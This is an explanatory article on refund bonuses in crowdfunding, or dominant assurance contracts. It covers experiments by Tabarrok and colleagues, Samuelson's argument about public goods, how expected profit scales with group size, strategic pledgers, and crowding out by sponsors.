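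A newer experiment by the same three economists studies property owners deciding whether to sell when a project needs several of them to agree. Owners who hold out can earn more if enough others sell. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had increased sales by 35 percent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

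### Unknown values and unwanted pledges

Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to understate what a public good is worth to them. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Samuelson's conclusion that no decentralised pricing system can provide the right amount of such goods. The challenge is convincing when an organiser knows roughly what the good is worth to each person, but much less so otherwise.

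Tabarrok's 1998 paper models the harder case. Each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the organiser chooses the most profitable contract. In a large group, this contract requires about half the people to sign and succeeds only half the time. The bonus has to be about as large as the price.

Such a contract also raises very little money. Tabarrok says the expected profit is proportional to the number of people, but under the paper's formula it grows only with the square root of that number. Before production costs, an organiser would expect about 2 from 100 people who value the good at 50 in total, and about 20 from 10,000 people who value it at 5,000 in total. The organiser earns money only to the extent that people think they might be decisive, and any one person is unlikely to be decisive in a large crowd. The blog post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance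 contracts* argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise much for a similar reason, since it is usually hard to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum.

Bonuses may also attract people who don't want the good and pledge only because they expect the fund to fail. A commenter in the online discussion *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* argues that a small bonus rarely justifies the risk that the fund succeeds and they have to pay. With a 20 percent bonus, someone who has no use for the good gains on average only if the chance of failure is above 83 percent. Such people could still profit from a project that is clearly going to fail.

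That risk can help contributors, because it makes bonuses more expensive for organisers with weak projects. In an experiment reported in *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), organisers offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones. Investors were more than three times as likely to put money into a project with a bonus as into one without.

A sponsor who cares about the good may be tempted to pay for it if the players fail to fund it. Hall tested a version of this in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, where the government used tax money to provide the good whenever voluntary contributions fell short. People contributed less than they did when a shortfall meant going without the good. If the ten players expected a sponsor to supply all six units after a failure, each could withhold and end with 2.8, while a sixth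 contributor would end with 1.8. A refund bonus avoids this problem only if the sponsor is prepared to let the project fail and pay the contributors.
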